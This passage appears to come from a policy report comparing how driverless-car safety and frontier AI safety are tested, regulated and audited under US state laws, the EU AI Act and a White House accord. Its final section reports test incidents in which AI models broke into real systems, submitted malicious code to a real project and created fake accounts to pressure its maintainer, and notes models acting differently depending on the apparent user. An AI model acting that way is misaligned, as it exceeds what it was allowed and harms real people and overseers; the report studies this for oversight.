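3. For 95 per cent confidence, a car no safer than a human should have only a 5 per cent chance of such a clean record. That means Rⁿ = 0.05, or n = ln(0.05) / ln(R).
4. The answer is about 275 million miles.

Human drivers would average three deaths over about 275 million miles, and by luck alone they would have none about one time in 20. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so human drivers would average three injuries in only 3.9 million miles.

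If the cars kill one person during testing, the distance required rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and a second death raises it to about 580 million. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in deaths compared with human drivers, a company would need to drive its cars 11 billion miles. Young (2020) objected in *Automated Driving System Safety* that such estimates rely on the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, and proposed other statistics for small numbers of deaths. But no choice of statistics changes Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion that test-driving cars before launch cannot prove that they rarely kill people.

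### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. That is almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation, but it does not prove that the cars kill fewer people, because the calculation requires a record with no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts because the human death rate includes crashes that the driver did not cause. That rate also covers motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

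Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. If its cars cut deaths by 80 per cent from the 2013 national rate, 580 million miles would very probably be enough to show an improvement. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it could reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

The evidence on injuries is already strong. The table gives Waymo's figures for crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault.

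| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports on passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers, because the government estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. This adjustment makes Waymo look better by comparison, but without it the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

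Another objection is that a driverless car often has nobody in it to hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 66 per cent of crashes involving human-driven vehicles caused an injury, compared with 44 per cent for driverless cars with someone aboard and 14 per cent for empty ones. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in severity between driverless and human crashes. They probably account for much less of Waymo's overall advantage, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes.

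These human averages are also a lower standard than Britain's "careful and competent" driver. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than theirs.

### An outside check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for IIHS. Companies have had to report scrapes an ordinary driver would ignore, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept about 22 per cent of the 736 crashes from 2021–2024. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower,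 very close to Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo puts its reduction in San Francisco at 90 per cent, but that figure covers injury crashes and uses a human benchmark adjusted for neighbourhood. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that during the study Waymo was not running driverless cars on freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen.

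IIHS used mileage supplied by Waymo and crash descriptions written by the companies, so its check was not fully independent. Jang shows how much the wording of such descriptions can matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but using a language model to classify the companies' descriptions gave the same result in only seven. The companies also fill in the forms differently. Waymo enters "none" for the driver of a driverless car, while General Motors' Cruise described its cars as remotely operated. Searching for "none" in the 2021–2024 reports returns 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

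A tow is a poor sign of a serious crash, because operators collect any automated car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely damaged. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

Using the recorded damage rather than the descriptions, Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, other vehicles hit driverless cars from behind about eight times as often as the reverse. Abrupt braking by the driverless cars is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers.

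### What the insurance claims add

Insurance claims do not depend on a company's account of its own crashes. They also come closer to measuring fault, because people claim against a driver they think owes them money. Researchers from Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers in the same zip codes. In the first study, published in 2024, Waymo had 76 per cent fewer property-damage claims over 3.8 million miles and no injury claims.

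The second study covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property-damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with those for people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, Waymo's claims were still 86 and 90 per cent lower, so newer vehicles explain little of its advantage.

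Waymo employees helped write both studies, and Swiss Re would benefit from a larger market for insuring driverless cars, though an insurer also loses money if it underestimates a risk. The small number of claims is a more serious limitation. In the second study, Waymo had only two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers, and injury claims can take years to arrive and settle. Outsiders also cannot repeat the work, because the human claims data are private.

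### How single events changed practice

Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway-safety officials, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by an isolated incident or a viral video. Such data are good for estimating how often cars crash, but a single incident can expose a specific fault that averages hide. Three incidents have changed what companies do more than any statistic has.

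In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her movement, so it could not predict her path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. It had also reduced the staff in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

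Arizona suspended Uber's testing. When the company resumed tests in Pennsylvania that December, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention and kept the car's factory-installed automatic braking on. An engineer elsewhere could copy all three measures.

The Cruise case of October 2023 was mainly about the company's honesty. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report to NHTSA. On 24 October, California's motor-vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise changed the software in 950 cars so they would stay put after such a collision. It later admitted to filing a false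 report and paid a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

*Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise's crashed significantly more often. Both companies had permission to carry passengers in the city, so passengers could learn little about safety from a permit alone.

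In November 2026, Fortune reported that several Waymo cars had driven into a freeway construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to operate on city streets. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, according to Carscoops.

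Waymo says the freeway incidents caused no crashes or injuries, so they would not have changed its crash rate. Its published comparison with human drivers also leaves out freeways. A regulator that watched only injury figures would have seen no sign of the problem until a car hit a worker or police officer.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

Courts have said more about driver-assistance systems than about driverless cars. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit Naibel Benavides, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly injured.

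The plaintiffs agreed that McGee had been careless, and he settled with them separately. They argued that Tesla's design and marketing made this kind of carelessness more likely, because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. Their lawyers also told the court that by choosing the name "Autopilot", Tesla showed it was willing to mislead customers, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla replied that the car had no defect and that McGee had caused the crash by looking away and pressing the accelerator.

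In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the fault on McGee and one-third on Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages (Autoblog, *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial.

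In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit, the court that struck down the FTC's order in *LabMD*. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla. Electrek reports that they asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce the total from about $243 million to $170 million. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury held the driver primarily responsible.

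### What should an engineer change?

Suppose that the verdict survives and an engineer at another carmaker wants to avoid a similar one. The evidence at trial suggests at least four changes:

- Block the system on roads it was not designed for.
- Watch the driver's eyes with a camera and slow the car if they leave the road.
- Keep emergency braking active even when the driver presses the accelerator.
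- Give the product a more modest name.

The jury did not say which of these would have been enough. It found Tesla's design and warnings defective and awarded damages, but it did not specify how many seconds a driver may look away. The FTC's early complaints had a similar problem, because they alleged that several failures "taken together" were unreasonable.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, objects that the verdict creates a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. On its own, this objection is weak, because Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* that following common practice is not a complete defence. But Hand named the missing device, a working radio, while carmakers have to guess from the Tesla verdict which features they need to add.

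The table puts the five questions to the four kinds of evidence.

| Question | Crash rates | Insurance claims | Permit suspensions | Jury verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Yes | Yes, if the victim claims | Yes, to one dangerous behaviour | Yes, to one crash |
| Is there a pass mark in advance? | No; human drivers are a benchmark, but no US regulator has set a limit | No | No; officials decide case by case | No; the jury decides afterwards |
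| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Yes for Waymo, but not for companies that keep mileage secret | Not without private data | Partly, if the evidence is public | No; another jury might disagree |
| Does failure have a consequence? | Not automatically | Higher insurance costs | The cars leave the road | Damages, if the verdict survives |
| Does anyone revise it? | NHTSA has amended the reporting order | Researchers can add new claims | After each serious event | Only through appeals and new cases |

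A regulator can follow up on whether a fix worked, which a jury cannot do. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings to Autopilot, after NHTSA found that the system's checks on drivers might be inadequate. Four months later the agency opened a new investigation into whether the changes had worked. The Miami jury reached its verdict on a car built in 2019 more than a year after that investigation opened.

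## What must AI developers do now, and who checks it?

Legislators in the United States and the European Union have required developers of advanced AI models to write a safety plan, publish at least part of it and keep to it. No regulator in either place has to approve a model before its release, whereas the FDA must clear an infusion pump before it is sold. A meat plant under HACCP also sets its own limits, but scientists already knew how to test meat for bacteria. They agree much less about how to test an AI model for the dangers these laws address.

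### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers frontier developers, companies that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Discrimination and bad medical advice fall outside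 the definition.

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards the developer will then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the risks from using its models inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds, tests and safeguards, and decides whether the results are good enough. The law doesn't prescribe a test or ban the release of a model that fails one. Because the developer only has to describe its approach, it could arguably meet the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them.

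But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a violation. The FTC's first security cases likewise held companies to what they had promised. How well this method works depends on how specific the promise is. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that solves more than 20 per cent of a set of virus-laboratory problems until specialists have spent 100 hours trying to defeat its safeguards. Another promises "appropriate safeguards" for dangerous models. If the first developer's model solves 30 per cent of the problems and is released after only 40 hours of such testing, the developer's own records prove the violation. In a case against the second, each side would call an expert, as in the hearing that the Eleventh Circuit imagined in *LabMD*. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise as little as possible.

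With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

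Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. For any company that counts as large, each penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

### Why legislators trusted the developers

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the reasoning behind California's approach. Because AI changes so quickly, policymakers who write detailed rules now may entrench practices that don't work, but if they wait, the public may face serious risks without protection. California therefore let developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies would check the companies' claims, and legislators could use what they learned to write better laws. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier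 AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor had commissioned.

Cybersecurity supports the first half of this argument, since official demands for regular password changes and secrecy labels turned out badly. The second half is weaker in practice, because SB 53 doesn't require an audit or give any agency a specific right to inspect or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect whistleblowers from retaliation if they are employees who manage the risk of serious incidents, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

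Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say that California still needs to build more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research and might then improve very rapidly. The law is poorly suited to that last problem because its public reports are due when a model is released. If a company keeps a powerful model for its own researchers, the state gets confidential summaries and the public may learn little.

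### New York weakened its bill, and Illinois added an audit

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The governor negotiated changes, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text drops the ban and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that it also omits the outside audits in earlier drafts.

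The remaining provisions of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follow California's law but add a few useful requirements and powers. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, which makes an empty answer harder to defend. Large developers must register with a new office in the state's financial regulator and pay its costs. The office can also write rules and require more reporting, so New York could clarify the vague parts without passing another law.

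The Illinois General Assembly restored the audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Large developers must register from 2027. From 2028, they must also publish a framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as the first American law to require such audits.

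All three states regulate the developer's process. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in other states.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Act let the European Commission enforce them from August 2026. A developer must:

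- evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and have testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks;
- report serious incidents "without undue delay";
- ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection".

These duties go further than California's because the developer has to test the model and reduce the risks. But their wording is just as open-ended, and no harmonised standard yet explains what they require. Until one does, developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way.

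Under the Code, a developer works through the following steps:

1. It identifies the risks to study. Four are compulsory: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
2. It sets criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable.
3. It tests the model and compares the results with the criteria.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable.
5. It sends a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office.

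The developer therefore decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, as medical device makers do under ISO 14971. It must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are scarce.

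The EU also has stronger powers to check compliance. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand access to it, and order a company to withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million.

The table compares what the four laws ask of a large developer.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
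|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer decides | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | The same, but it must explain them "in detail" | The same as California | Most tests, and which risks are acceptable |
| What it publishes | Framework and a report on each model | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
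| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions; the Commission can test |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

### Which incidents count

The three states also require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Their shared definition of a "critical safety incident" covers four kinds of event:

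- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and a person is hurt or killed;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

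This leaves out some events that ought to worry a regulator. Singer and colleagues write that models have already exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. If a model broke into another company's database and did $2 million of damage, but injured nobody and didn't deceive its developer, the developer would probably have no duty to tell any of the three states. The first and third categories require an injury, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the fourth requires deception. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to report a serious cyberattack involving the model within five days.

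NHTSA's reporting order for driverless cars is much broader and covers even minor crashes. A system that records only disasters cannot show whether close calls are becoming more common. California's reports are also exempt from public-records requests. From January 2027 the state will publish anonymised, aggregated information, but that may not be enough for another developer to learn what went wrong. By contrast, after Uber's fatal crash in Arizona, any engineer could read how the software had failed.

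### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

The federal government has so far favoured voluntary agreements. On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with AI companies. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

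The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the six companies that signed it (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to a timetable, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

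All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadlines that do exist are in an odd order, because the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards have to be in place. Each company will then write the standards its own auditor may use to judge it. Still, the accord could produce an outside review much sooner than the Illinois law will.

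Congress is considering stricter rules, but none has passed. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others.

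Here is how the arrangements already in place do on the five questions from the first section.

| Question | California and New York | Illinois audit | Article 55 and Code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the test tied to the harm? | Only if the developer chooses a good one | Indirectly; it checks compliance | Yes in aim, for four named risks | Unknown until the companies write their standards |
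| Is there a pass mark in advance? | The developer sets its own | "Substantially complied" | The developer sets its own | Each company is to set its own |
| Can an outsider repeat the test? | Not from the published summaries | Another auditor could, with the same access | The Commission can run its own tests | Nothing guarantees it |
| Does failure have a consequence? | A fine for breaking the framework | A published report, and perhaps a fine | A fine or an order to withdraw the model | None in law |
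| Does anyone revise it? | The developer, at least once a year | The auditor can recommend changes | The developer; standards bodies may replace the Code | The companies |

### What an auditor would check

The Illinois audit establishes whether a developer followed its own framework, not whether its model is safe. The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority.

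If the developer with a threshold of 20 per cent on virus-laboratory problems releases a model that scores 18 per cent, the auditor should find that it complied. The law doesn't require the auditor to consider whether the threshold should have been 10 per cent, or how well the problems predict whether someone could make a weapon. European inspectors had a similarly narrow job when they approved PIP's paperwork without testing its breast implants.

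A compliance audit would still be useful. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer skipped or shortened a test, or released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, but an auditor with access to the records could. However, a company may release and replace a model between two annual audits, so the report could arrive too late to affect the launch.

### Access to documents, models and people

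The Illinois auditor can see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on its own premises and can restrict copying or note-taking. These limits are understandable, since a leak could help someone steal a model, but they also make the auditor's work harder to check later. The law doesn't mention staff interviews or time to run new tests on the model, so an auditor who needs them may have to argue that they count as "materials".

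Access to staff may be the most important omission. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them none. He thinks auditors primarily need to talk to staff, who can explain which documents matter.

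In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have about the same access as its own risk teams and could publish their findings. This would largely solve the access problem. But Chiodo warned that evaluators who worked and socialised with a company's staff would find it hard to criticise people who had become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

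They also distrusted Anthropic's plan to keep the right to redact. Amodei said that Anthropic could withhold sensitive security, legal or proprietary information but could not remove a finding just for being unfavourable. Edwards replied that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The same concern applies in Illinois, where the developer publishes the audit report with "appropriate redactions" and the audit provisions entitle even the attorney general only to a redacted copy.

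Even with full access to a model, an auditor might not see what an ordinary user sees. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, found that models behaved slightly differently depending on who appeared to be using them.

### Who pays, and who is qualified?

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the auditor will still want to be rehired next year. Merchants choose their PCI DSS assessors in the same way, and manufacturers choose Europe's notified bodies. The FTC's order against Illuminate was stricter because the agency could reject the company's choice of assessor. A state could go further by charging developers a fee, as New York does to fund its new office, and using the money to hire the auditors itself.

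A public tester may not be fully independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the federal AI safety centre in the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That would not necessarily change any test result, but it could make people doubt a favourable one, particularly as the White House has also negotiated an accord with the companies.

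Qualified auditors are also scarce. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because people can't properly check work they don't understand. Much of the relevant expertise is inside the companies, and people move between companies, think tanks and government. Of those who worked on or advised *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves aren't improper, but they make it harder to find an auditor with no ties to the company and no hope of working there.

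### An audit without agreed criteria

SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but Krywko reports that none exist for a rigorous audit of a frontier AI developer. Two honest auditors could therefore examine the same company and reach different conclusions, as evaluators sometimes did under the Orange Book.

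Other states have begun to fill the gap, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (2026). In California, SB 813 requires a state agency to convene working groups to develop standards and procedures for auditors, while AB 1405 creates a public register and bans unregistered people from offering AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A register can exclude people who are unqualified or have a record of misconduct, but qualified auditors would still need a standard for how much testing is enough.

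The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that audit large companies. It argues that auditors have a strong reason to protect their reputations, because Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, an energy company that had committed fraud. But that incentive did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, and Andersen earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it. In 2002 Congress restricted such consulting and created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. SB 315 creates no equivalent board and sets no penalty for careless auditing.

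### How an audit law can fail

Audits have wide support despite these problems. Johnson (2026), in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want to make them mandatory. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) gives the main reasons: outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring different expertise, which can reveal risks the company has missed. Insiders can miss a great deal, as they did in the Nimrod safety case.

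But the same organisation, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. A company could use a favourable report on its paperwork to reassure customers or a court about a model that nobody outside the company had tested.

One example is a 2021 New York City law on software that helps employers choose whom to hire. Employers must commission a yearly audit for bias and publish a summary. The Center for Democracy and Technology concludes that the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change much. It covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. When Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024, they found audit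 reports from only 18. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no report might have decided that the law didn't apply.

The city's law also has no pass mark. An auditor calculates how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group, but an employer with a very uneven result can publish it and keep using the software. A developer in Illinois could likewise publish an unfavourable audit and keep selling its model. The attorney general could sue over the violations the auditor found, but the penalty for a first violation would be at most $1 million.

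## Could standards bodies or the AI companies agree on tests that mean something?

Illinois requires auditors to follow accepted standards that do not yet exist. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act similarly requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, but no harmonised standard specifies what those are.

### From Article 55 to a cyberattack test

Cyberattacks are a good example because the EU's Code of Practice requires every developer that follows it to study them. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described a relevant test that had gone wrong. AISI did not run the test to enforce the EU law, but the test used a common format.

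UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times on several models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Forty-three of the runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI connected the models to the internet and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do at their most dangerous. The table shows how a safety duty covering this risk becomes a test.

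| Step | For a cyberattack test | Is there agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods and mitigate the risks | Yes, in law |
| Hazard | The model helps someone attack a computer network | Yes, in the Code |
| Safeguard | Train the model to refuse, filter dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users | On the types, but not on how strong they must be |
| Test method | Set a challenge in a simulated network and count how often the model gets the flag | On the format, but not on the conditions |
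| Pass mark | None | **No; agreement runs out here** |
| Evidence | Transcripts and a success rate | Each developer decides what to publish |
| Consequence | The developer decides whether to release the model | The Commission can order a withdrawal, but has no agreed score to cite |

Suppose a model solves a capture-the-flag hacking challenge in 30 of 43 runs. One developer might release it with filters, and another might hold it back. A third might release it without filters because skilled human hackers can already solve the same challenge. All three could say they had used a state-of-the-art test.

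Standards bodies and AI companies would first have to agree on whether to test models with or without their filters, and there is already some disagreement about that. A test without filters shows what someone could do after stealing the model or defeating its safeguards, while a test with filters shows what an ordinary customer could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that cyber evaluations normally run without the safeguards the company adds to released models. A developer needs both results, so a useful protocol would have to require both tests.

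Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own tests. The same assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests and left them connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and found the fourth only after discovering that the search had missed some transcripts.

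AISI's most important finding was that a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of the 122 runs, nine of them with Mythos 5. AISI had not set out to measure this, and a report that gave only the number of flags would have left it out. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says this caused no real-world harm.

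Even for measuring bad behaviour, 43 runs are too few to support a precise pass mark. Nine out of 43 is 21 per cent, but if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. If a regulator had set a limit of 25 per cent, this test could not have shown whether Mythos 5 met it.

### Models outgrow their tests

Any pass mark for an AI model also has to stay meaningful as models rapidly improve. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measure took people eight hours or less.

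Models soon reached that limit. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A test that a strong model has nearly mastered cannot distinguish it from a much stronger one. If the law had required extra safeguards above 24 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether this model needed them.

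METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. At that rate, time horizons would go from one hour to past the eight-hour mark in less than 11 months, which is less time than most standards committees need to finish a draft.

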